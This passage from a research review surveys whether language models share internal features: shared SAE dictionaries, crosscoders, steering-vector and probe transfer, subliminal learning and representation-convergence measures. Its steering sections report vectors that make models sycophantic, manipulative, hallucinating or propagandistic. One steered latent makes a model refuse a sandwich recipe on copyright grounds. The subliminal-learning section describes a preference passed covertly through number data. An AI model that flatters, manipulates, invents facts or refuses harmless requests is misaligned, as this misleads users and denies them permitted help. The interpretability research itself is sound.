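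The Gemma-3 column shows that SharedSAE's common dictionary can describe Gemma-3 about as well as the other three models. The SPARC or crosscoder results alone could suggest that Gemma-3 has little in common with those models, so relying on a single method can be misleading.

The models also used many of the same latents. When 128 latents were selected separately for each model on the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four. For a typical latent, the activations in two models had a correlation of 0.785. This was 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs whose latents were matched afterwards, which implies about 0.44 for those SAEs.

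*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports similar agreement with a different method. It maps each language model's activations into a common space and then trains one SAE on that space, with 32 of its 32,768 latents active at a time. The Jaccard similarity between two models' active latents was 0.59 to 0.61, so they shared about 24 of the 32. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE.

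### Does each model use the common dictionary?

SharedSAE is good evidence that a shared dictionary is enough to describe these four models. It doesn't show that each model uses the features in that dictionary, and Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned.

In the earlier example of three directions in a plane, two separately trained SAEs could describe the plane equally well with different sets of directions and have no matching latents. Joint training would give both models the same set, so all the latents would match. This would correctly show that both models contain the plane, but those three directions might not be special in either model.

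SharedSAE's high correlations may therefore come partly from removing arbitrary differences between SAEs, which is an advantage, and partly from training the encoders to agree. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that training directly encourages two of their three signs of sharing: the models activate the same latents, and they activate them to similar degrees. Training doesn't directly encourage the third sign, that a latent has the same meaning in every model.

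To test what the latents represent, they had a language model describe each one and checked how well the description predicted the latent's activity. Descriptions that predicted activity well in one model usually did so in the others, with an average correlation of 0.93 between models. However, only 17% of the latents had a description that met their standard in at least one model, so most of the dictionary remains unexplained.

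The latents' effects were less consistent between models than their meanings. Scores for how well a latent's effect on the output fitted its description had a correlation of only 0.37 between models, and scores for the latent's influence on the output had a correlation of 0.48. Two models may activate a latent on the same text but use the information differently, as Bricken and colleagues also found in one-layer Transformers.

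The researchers also added new models to a finished dictionary, training a new encoder and decoder for each model and leaving the existing encoders and decoders unchanged. For Qwen3.5-2B, most of whose layers use a form of attention that needs less compute than an ordinary Transformer's, the dictionary explained 97% as much variance as an SAE trained on that model alone. For Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a different developer, the figure was 101%. Neither model had influenced which latents the dictionary contained, so the dictionary isn't just a compromise between the original models. But the new encoders still learned from the latents selected using the original models, and each new decoder could give every latent a new direction.

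Explained variance also barely reflects rare features. A feature active once in 100,000 tokens contributes almost nothing to the total, so a model could have thousands of such features that no other model has without noticeably increasing the gap between 0.803 and 0.831.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken wanted to find exactly those differences that a common dictionary tends to miss. Their dedicated feature crosscoder divides the latents into three groups before training. One group can rebuild only model A, another can rebuild only model B, and the third can rebuild both:

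a^A ≈ (A's latents) + (shared latents),  a^B ≈ (B's latents) + (shared latents)

Each of A's latents has its decoder vector for B fixed at zero, so it can't become shared during training, and it doesn't compete with shared latents for a place in the dictionary.

In Jiralerspong and Bricken's test on artificial data, the two models had 2,048 concepts in total, including 51 exclusive to each model. They scrambled the second model's coordinates to imitate a different architecture. The dedicated crosscoder found more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary one, especially when it had fewer latents than there were concepts, as is probably the case for real models. It also usually produced more false alarms, meaning latents in an exclusive group that represented a shared concept or no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety check, where missing a dangerous difference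 is worse than investigating a harmless one.

Nobody knows which concepts are truly exclusive to one real model, so the researchers devised an exclusivity score. They first fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. For each latent, they steered the first model with the latent's decoder vector and the second model with the mapped version of that vector. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the two models' responses were, from 1 for different to 5 for identical. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating, so a latent scores 5 if its effect doesn't carry over at all.

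In the comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the dedicated crosscoder's exclusive latents were more likely to score 5 than those of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. The shared latents scored nearly the same with both methods, and both crosscoders explained 0.817 of the variance. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked the shared part separately by using it to transfer vectors for traits such as sycophancy from Llama to Qwen.

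Most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, but a few did. In Qwen, one latent controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the latent produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer. Other Qwen latents concerned the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, which turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority. This latent and the Chinese Communist Party latent each had almost no effect in the other model.

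A second comparison paired GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS had one latent that made it identify itself as ChatGPT and another that controlled whether it refused requests for copyrighted text. When the researchers strengthened the second latent, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. They hadn't known about this difference in advance. The DeepSeek model also had a latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, but this isn't independent confirmation, because DeepSeek built it on Qwen3-8B.

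In these experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved 5% of the latents as exclusive. They chose this figure before training, so it does not measure how much the models differ. The same setting would reserve 5% even if the two models were identical. With 1% and 3%, they still found the main political latents but missed some of the narrower ones about China.

The results also varied with the crosscoder's random seed. Across five runs, including the two with smaller exclusive groups, the Chinese Communist Party latent appeared every time, the American exceptionalism latent four times, and the narrower Chinese political latents two or three times. A latent missing from one run may still represent a real difference between the models.

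Finally, "exclusive" describes how a model represents a concept, and the other model may still have learned about that concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken emphasise that Llama has learned about the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They claim only that it has no single direction corresponding to Qwen's. Even this claim depends on the quality of the linear map behind the exclusivity score. A high score could mean only that the map is poor for an uncommon topic, as Chen and colleagues' map between two Gemma models was for Greek.

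## Moving a concept from one model to another

Ognev and colleagues found that two latents in their shared dictionary can be active on the same text and still affect the models' outputs differently. So a stronger test of whether two models share a concept is to translate the concept's direction from one model into the other and see whether it changes behaviour in the same way.

### Steering and fitted maps

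Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations while it writes. To steer with a latent, Jiralerspong and Bricken replace the residual-stream vector x at every token with

x′ = x + α s d

where d is the latent's decoder vector, s is its highest activation in the training data, and α is the steering strength. Researchers can also find a direction without an SAE. They average a model's activations over texts that have some property, such as positive sentiment, and subtract the average over texts that lack it. The result is called the mean difference.

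A second model can't use this direction as it stands, because its activation space has different coordinates. The usual solution is to run both models on the same ordinary text, record pairs of activation vectors h_A and h_B, and find the matrix M and constant vector b that minimise

Σ ‖M h_A + b − h_B‖² + λ‖M‖²

The last term keeps the entries of M small so that the map doesn't fit noise. If the models have different tokenizers, the researchers also have to decide which activations to pair. When one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and the other splits it into "198" and "9", Jiralerspong and Bricken pair the activation at "1989" with the one at "9".

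A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels out:

(M h₁ + b) − (M h₂ + b) = M(h₁ − h₂)

The right translation of a steering vector v is therefore Mv. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which maps steering vectors from small models to larger ones, adds the constant anyway. Jiralerspong and Bricken also add it when they calculate their exclusivity score. This adds the same offset to every translated vector, whatever concept it represents.

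### Three character traits, from Llama to Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken computed "evil", "hallucinating" and "sycophantic" vectors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and moved them to Qwen3-8B. Instead of a fitted map, they used the shared latents of their dedicated feature crosscoder:

1. They found the ten shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity with the trait vector.
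2. They averaged the Qwen decoder vectors of the same ten latents, weighted by those similarities.
3. They rescaled the result to the length of the original vector.

The sycophantic vector made Qwen agree excessively and flatter the user, much as it had with Llama. The hallucinating vector made both models invent Nobel Prize winners. The evil vector made Llama's answers dark and nihilistic, and Qwen's manipulative and predatory. Jiralerspong and Bricken highlight the sycophantic transfer and call the two models' behaviour "remarkably similar". They don't rank the three vectors, and they give example answers rather than success rates, so we can't tell which worked best.

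No single latent captured any of the traits. Among the crosscoder's 131,072 latents, the highest cosine similarity was 0.38 for sycophantic, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucinating. The ten latents for evil included ones for sadistic violence, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety rules. Those for hallucinating were mostly about style, such as formal writing, corporate language and numbered lists, though one responded to satirical news. Qwen may therefore have invented prize winners because the vector pushed it towards official-sounding prose, rather than because the models share a direction for making things up.

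Many other directions did not transfer. When Jiralerspong and Bricken steered Llama with a latent for floating islands, it described floating island resorts. When they used a fitted map to move the same direction to Qwen, Qwen began to repeat "the user is the user". This latent received the highest possible exclusivity score, as did Llama latents for hiking trails and winter storms and Qwen latents for leap years and installing software on Linux.

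Both models have surely learned about all of these things, so the problem may be the map. Qwen produced similar repetitions about "the user" when steered with translations of two unrelated Llama latents, which could happen if the added constant, or steering too strongly, had disrupted it. The models may also represent the same concept differently. Each model's exclusive group contained latents for hacking, violence and medical misinformation, although both models refused similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect the two models produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms.

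### Detecting a concept and changing it

The best direction for detecting a concept is often not the best one for steering. Suppose that positive sentiment moves an activation by 1 along each of two axes, and that within both positive and negative texts, activations have a variance of 1 along the first axis and 9 along the second. The best detector divides each shift by the variance, which gives (1, 1/9), so it gives little weight to the second axis. The mean difference between positive and negative texts is (1, 1), so steering along the detector's direction would leave out most of the change along the second axis. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.78.

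*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this separation for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Across ten layers in each model, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best detectors in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

They then moved both kinds of direction between the three models, using maps fitted on neutral text. A detector, or probe, needs a different translation from a steering vector. It gives each activation a score w · h_A. If a reverse map M′ predicts model A's activations from model B's, then

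w · h_A ≈ w · (M′h_B + b′) = (M′ᵀw) · h_B + constant

so the probe for model B is M′ᵀw.

Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. For example, if a model's own probe ranks a true answer above a false one 90% of the time, it beats chance by 40 percentage points. A transferred probe that keeps 85% of that margin ranks the true answer higher 84% of the time.

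Steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect when transferred in 11 of 12 comparisons (six directions of transfer for each of two concepts). To make the test fair, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted every vector's strength until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same fixed amount. The result is still tentative, because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria for strong or weak sharing that they had set in advance.

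The gap suggests that a linear map can preserve the information that a statement is true while losing part of how the later layers use it. Whether two models "share" truthfulness therefore depends partly on whether researchers want to read it or change it.

### Words, images and refusals

For single words, even a very restricted map works well. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, start from each word's effect on the output. If u_t is the vector that gives word t its score in the last layer, and J is the average effect that a small change at an earlier layer has on the last one, then

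v_t = Jᵀu_t

is the direction at the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to write the word. They fitted maps between the word vectors of language models from different families on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. A rotation achieved 92% of the steering effect of an unrestricted linear map.

A linear map can also stretch and skew the space, and one model's activation space could be a stretched version of another's, with later layers compensating for the difference. The rotation's success therefore shows that the models arrange these word directions at similar angles. But the 92% is relative to another fitted map, not to the receiving model's own vectors.

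Some of these directions transferred from text to images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" vectors in Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text, and rotated it into Qwen3-VL-2B, which also processes images. Adding it to a photograph of a dog changed the model's answer from "dog" to "elephant", but only when they added it to the part of the image they asked about. They also steered image classifiers that had never been trained on text. These experiments targeted concrete objects that have a word or class label, so the results may not extend to traits such as sycophancy.

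*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits its map only on the vectors that models use to score output tokens, so it needs no activations. Steering vectors moved from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version mostly had effects similar to those in the original model. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) used learned maps to transfer directions that make models refuse harmful requests.

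The same map can work for some concepts and fail for others. Chen and colleagues found that transferred vectors for answering in a particular language worked well for some languages but not others, and that vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

### One adapter pair for each model

*One Adapter Pair per Model* gives each model one linear map into a common 3,072-dimensional space and one back out, with small networks between them that all the models share. Five models therefore need 10 linear maps, rather than the 20 needed to map each model directly to every other. The researchers train these maps to rebuild each model's activations from its own and from the others', and to place the same text at nearby points in the common space. To add a model later, they train only that model's two maps.

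They trained the system on four models, from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM2 and Falcon families, and then added OLMo-2-7B. They chose the models in a way that favoured success. Before training, they fitted a simple linear map between Llama-3.2-3B and each of nine candidates, and measured how often it picked out the matching text from 4,096 options. Four candidates scored 98.6% or more. They excluded the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, which scored at most 4.7%.

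The results therefore apply to models for which simple maps were already known to work. The excluded models could still share many concepts with the rest. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes to and from a larger Gemma 3 model, and SharedSAE's common dictionary described a smaller Gemma 3 model well.

For the models that passed, the common space preserved a lot of information. Researchers trained probes for nine properties, including toxicity and sentiment, on the four original models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo.

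A second test used a tool built to describe the activations of another model, Qwen2.5-7B, in words. The researchers translated other models' activations into Qwen2.5-7B's space, and a classifier used the tool's descriptions to identify which of nine kinds of text each model had processed. The classifier was right 88–94% of the time for the four original models and 85% for OLMo, compared with 95% for Qwen2.5-7B itself. But it recognised only 6% of OLMo's sentiment texts. The sentiment probe scored 0.968 on OLMo, so the information was present in the common space but was lost before it reached the tool.

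The study also compares individual latents of an SAE trained on the common space. For each of 590 candidate latents, it measures the overlap between the sets of texts that activate the latent most strongly in different models. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.569, which means that two sets of equal size would share about 73% of their texts. The 590 candidates were not a random sample of the SAE's 32,768 latents, so this median may not be typical of the SAE as a whole.

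None of these tests involves steering. The closest experiment took an activation from the middle of model A, translated it, and let the upper layers of model B finish the prediction. The result matched B's normal prediction 72–88% of the time, while A and B running separately agreed only 59–67% of the time. B's upper layers can evidently use a translated activation. But the experiment replaced only the last token's activation, so B could still use its own activations for all the earlier text.

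### Copying a direction without a map

McCann argues that copying a direction's coordinates straight into another model, without a map, should fail even between two seeds of the same model, because their activation spaces differ by a random rotation. He also presents the argument in a LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*.

If he is right, the copied direction is unrelated to the correct one. In the 512 dimensions of Pythia-70m, the cosine similarity between them would typically have a magnitude of about 1/√512, or 0.04, and would be negative as often as positive. Adding the copied direction would shift the second model's activations by the right amount but in an arbitrary direction. The two models could still share the concept, since rotating the copied direction to match the second model's space would give the correct one.

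McCann's evidence comes from nine seeds of Pythia-70m. He fitted the rotation R that best aligned one seed's activations with another's, then measured its distance from the identity matrix. The average distance was 31.99, almost exactly what a random rotation should give (about √(2d) in d dimensions, which is 32.00 here). The eigenvalues of R, which describe the angles through which it turns the space, were also distributed like those of a random rotation.

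These tests can't rule out every kind of structure. A matrix that moves each coordinate one place along also has a distance of exactly 32 from I and evenly spread eigenvalues, although nothing about it is random. McCann separately ruled out simple reorderings like this one, but other structured rotations could pass the same tests. The high similarity of the unrotated decoder vectors, discussed earlier, also remains unexplained.

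A rotation doesn't account for all of the difference between seeds either. McCann ran one seed's SAE on both seeds and measured how well each latent's activations correlated between them. The average correlation was at most 0.08 before he rotated the other seed's activations and 0.25 to 0.44 after, so the rotation helps, but many latents still respond to different text. The SAE also explained 85–99% of the variance in the rotated activations, but this is weaker evidence that the features match, because an SAE can score well on activations that contain no features. In McCann's smaller test network, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations scored 94–98%.

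McCann also copied three steering vectors between Pythia seeds without rotating them. He calls the result "inverted", which the post explains as steering in the opposite direction. The Pythia measurements don't show a reversal, because they record only the size of the change in output, which can't be negative. The change was 1.8 to 10 times as large as in the original model. A random rotation would also be no more likely to reverse the steering than to transfer it correctly. Steering with the rotated vectors is the obvious next test, but the post lists it only as a prediction.

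Directions are much easier to copy within one training run. Between an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia seed, the distance of R from I was 16.81, so coordinate axes had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with their rotated versions, compared with roughly zero between seeds. McCann made this comparison only once, at one layer, but the result would help to explain why some information transfers only between models with a common origin.

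### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) transferred a preference from one language model to another through sequences of numbers. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, had it write the sequences, and removed anything that wasn't a number. They then trained a copy of the original model on the filtered sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the training.

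The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. For example, numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference on to Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same initial weights, were an exception.

In a smaller experiment, Cloud and colleagues isolated the role of the initial weights. They trained a teacher to recognise handwritten digits and gave it three extra outputs unrelated to the task. A student learned to imitate only those extra outputs, on images of random noise. It could then recognise more than half of the real digits it was tested on, but only if it had started from the same random weights as the teacher.

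They also proved why this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher a small distance to θ₀ + εd. If J contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights, the teacher's outputs change by about εJd. A student that takes one small step towards imitating them, with squared error as its loss, changes its weights in proportion to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is proportional to

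d · (JᵀJd) = ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever inputs it trains on. This guarantee disappears if the student starts from other weights. Its derivatives are different, and most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's has nothing to do with what the teacher learned.

The failure of subliminal learning between different models doesn't show that they have private concepts, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that they do. GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5-7B can both write about owls, and a plain instruction to love owls is meaningful to both, but they don't share the accidental connection between owls and numbers. A change that makes a model favour owls also alters its choice of numbers, and the effect depends on the model's weights, so one model's numbers carry no useful signal for the other. A fitted map can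 correct for differences between activation spaces because it learns from pairs of activations on the same text, which a student trained on numbers doesn't have.

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, later traced the signal to a small set of tokens in the data where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect, and even paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

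## Convergence of whole representations

Moving a direction between models tests one concept at a time. Other researchers compare whole activation spaces by testing whether inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. They don't have to match neurons or latents, so they can even compare an image model with a text model.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

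*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and Huh and colleagues expect models trained on either to recover more and more of the same underlying world.

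Huh and colleagues give three reasons why models' representations would converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves models less room to differ. If there is one best representation, larger models are more likely to find it. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency is stronger in larger models.

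They also prove that certain models converge in an idealised world. Suppose the world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one image and one sentence, with no information lost in either. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best such model gives two observations a and b vectors whose inner product is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

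where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. Replacing every image with its sentence doesn't change these probabilities, so the image model and the text model arrive at the same inner products.

### Two measures of similarity

**Centred kernel alignment** (CKA) compares tables of inner products. Run a model on n inputs, subtract the average activation, and write the results as the rows of a matrix X. The table XXᵀ then contains the inner product of every input with every other. If Y is the same matrix for a second model, the linear version of CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

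CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each table has one row and one column per input, so the models can have different widths. CKA is 1 if one space is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other.

**Mutual nearest neighbours** compares only which inputs are close together. For each input i, find its k nearest neighbours in each model, N_A(i) and N_B(i), and average the share they have in common:

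overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Changing the distances has no effect on this score as long as every input keeps the same neighbours.

Both measures can be low even for models that perform equally well. For example, two networks can solve modular addition by placing the numbers on circles but have no frequency in common, in which case the CKA between their representations is exactly zero. With a prime modulus, larger networks have no single best set of frequencies to converge on.

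### The original evidence and its limits

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models and found that those that performed well on more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared image models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its nearest neighbours for a caption matched an image model's nearest neighbours for the corresponding image.

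However, the highest overlap was only 0.16, so inputs shared on average fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" lists other limits to convergence. A sentence can't convey everything about watching a total solar eclipse, and an image can't easily convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper's proof doesn't cover observations that lose information, and it suggests that models might then agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. Consistent with this, more detailed captions raised the overlap between language and vision models. Systems built for one narrow task may not converge at all, and researchers' preference for human-like systems may explain some of the convergence so far.

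### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can look more similar even when they have nothing in common.

Part of the problem is that wider representations get higher CKA scores by chance. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are almost perpendicular, so the largest entries in each CKA table are the inner products of each input's vector with itself. This makes two tables look alike whatever the models represent. If the activations are independent random noise in d dimensions, CKA for n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for 100 dimensions, 0.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 4,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower, but Gröger and colleagues found that it also rises with width.

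The chance level for neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width. If two models are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, the expected overlap is 10/999, or about 0.01, which is an average of 0.1 shared neighbours out of ten.

Depth also inflates the scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be 2.6 standard deviations above the average for 144 pairs and 3.4 for 1,600. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent.

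To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images. They then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, several hundred times. If c is the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, a real score s becomes

calibrated score = max((s − c) / (1 − c), 0)

For example, a score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

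They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models, using 1,024 images with captions. These are the correlations between a language model's capability and its similarity to image models:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an unbiased estimator | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

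After the correction, the trend towards greater global similarity in more capable models largely disappears, but the trend towards greater neighbour overlap remains. All 204 pairs are still more similar than chance on both kinds of measure.

Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between nearby inputs, and found no alignment after the correction. They instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the distances between them.

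### Relations and distances

Unlike CKA, neighbour overlap covers only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences with a global measure that ignores exact distances. The measure is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A model's minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

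On the same 204 pairs, the shared part of the tree generally grew with model size, even after the correction from Gröger et al. You et al. conclude that models converge globally on which inputs are related. But at least half the links in any such tree join an input to its single nearest neighbour, so the tree is partly a local measure too. This probably explains some of the 0.968 correlation between the tree scores and the neighbour scores.

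They then required the distances to agree as well. Each neighbour or link that two models shared counted with a weight of

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

where D_A and D_B are its lengths in the two models, after adjusting for the overall scale of each space. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1 and 0.39 for τ = 0.1, but less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01.

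At these three settings, neighbour overlap fell to 85.6%, 39.2% and 5.8% of its original value, and the tree scores fell almost identically. Some decline is inevitable under a stricter rule, but the advantage of larger models also faded, both for neighbours and for the tree. Larger models seem to agree better than smaller ones on which inputs belong together, but their advantage is much less clear on how far apart those inputs should be.

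### How detailed is the agreement?

The surviving trend in neighbour overlap may still reflect agreement only on broad categories. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images are about 1% of the collection. Two models may agree on a neighbour only because such a small collection contains nothing closer. In a larger one, an image model might match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the car's caption with one about the same make.

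Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours in larger collections. When they compared each item's ten nearest neighbours, the overlap between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. The second figure is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million, but it means that the models shared less than 1% of neighbours on average. When the researchers instead compared the nearest 1% of the collection, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew.

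Using more data doesn't always cause the decline. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, however large the collection was. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed between 35% and 45% of the time.

Stronger language models agreed better with DINOv2 among 1,024 items, but this trend disappeared among a million items for k = 10. Even in the original small collection, newer language models didn't continue the trend when Koepke and colleagues measured capability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, though they partly continued it on tests closer to predicting text.

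Poor captions are one possible explanation for the low agreement. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations (2026)* reports that noise from using a single caption per item can change which models look best. With single captions, a 22-million-parameter text model showed higher agreement than every 7-billion-parameter language model in the study. After correction for this noise, it fell behind the Pythia models on one of the two datasets.

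Koepke and colleagues had an AI model write captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions improved agreement between image and language models, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. They also measured agreement with RSA, which compares rankings of distances and which Lan and colleagues had applied to SAE latents. On this measure, agreement between image and language models reached only 51–58% of the level between image models. With CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between inputs, it reached 83–92%.

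The distance rankings of six language models given the same captions matched far more closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 within a single image category. Separately trained language models can therefore arrange the same sentences very similarly, and the doubts about fine detail apply mainly to comparisons between images and text.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also notes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards, and that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap.

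### Similar representations and different reasoning

Two models that represent a problem similarly may still solve it differently. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 800 problems, 200 each on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

The main analysis used 14 of the models. The average CKA between models was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap was also higher on the first group, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. Pairs of models were also more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same answer (0.906).

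Mathematics was an exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work similarly. Averaged over the four subjects, CKA was only 0.02 higher on hard problems than on easy ones, which is weak support for a general rule that models are most alike where they fail.

The absolute CKA values are hard to interpret because Usama and Chang did not correct them for chance. Each group contained only about 200 problems. With so few inputs, two sets of random noise in 3,000 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.94. Chance can't easily explain the difference in CKA between hard and easy problems, since the two groups were nearly the same size.

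Untrained models were more similar to each other than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612 and a neighbour overlap of 0.592 compared with 0.435. Much of the similarity between language models could therefore come from giving similar architectures the same text, which makes the close agreement that Koepke and colleagues found harder to interpret.

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models take in problems similarly but produce their answers differently. However, they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274.

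A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was right 66% of the time on other models, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% on a larger set of problems. They take this as evidence that models share information about correctness without using it. But the probe might only detect how difficult a question looks, in which case there is little reason to expect that removing those directions would change the answer.

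The study is better evidence that similar representations don't guarantee similar reasoning than it is evidence of how differently the models reason.

### Why shared neighbours don't mean shared features

Networks can organise their inputs similarly while using different components. Wang, Baker and colleagues (*Embryology of a Language Model*, 2025) trained a small language model with 16 attention heads four times, using a different random seed each time. For each token in a text, they estimated how strongly each head supported or opposed predicting that token. They then used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data, to place tokens with similar sets of 16 estimates close together.

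All four seeds produced a similar overall shape, with the same kinds of tokens, such as numbers, word endings and repeated phrases, in the same places. The heads that did jobs such as induction differed between seeds. These results are compatible because renumbering the heads doesn't change which tokens have similar sets of numbers. UMAP can distort distances, so the evidence is only for coarse structure. It also concerns the heads' effects on predictions, not activations.

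The same applies to neurons and SAE latents. In the introductory two-neuron example, the neurons match only partly, but the distances between inputs are identical in both models, so CKA and neighbour overlap are both 1. Any model also scores perfectly when compared with itself, even though two SAEs trained on it can learn different latents.

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) attributes this difference to the methods' assumptions. Methods that align whole spaces allow for rotation and rescaling, while dictionary methods assume that each input contains only a few concepts. If one space were an exact rotation of another, and only one sparse dictionary fitted each, the two would have the same features. Agreement on neighbours is a much weaker condition than an exact rotation.

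Two models can have complete nearest-neighbour overlap while sharing few of their features. Suppose that two image models each have one feature for each of the same 100 animal species, and that both always place pictures of the same species closer together than pictures of different species. Within a species, model A arranges pictures by pose and model B by breed. If a collection has 11 pictures of each species, the ten nearest neighbours of any picture are the other ten of its species in both models, so the overlap is 1. If A also has 10 features for pose and B has 10 for breed, the models share 100 of their 110 features, or 91%. If they have 900 each instead, the models share only 10%, but the overlap is still 1.

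With 1,001 pictures of each species, the ten nearest neighbours depend on pose in A and on breed in B. If pose and breed are unrelated, the overlap falls to about 0.01, although the models' features haven't changed. The overlap can also be low when models share all their features. If two models both represent colour and shape, but colour affects distances much more in one and shape much more in the other, their nearest neighbours will be quite different.

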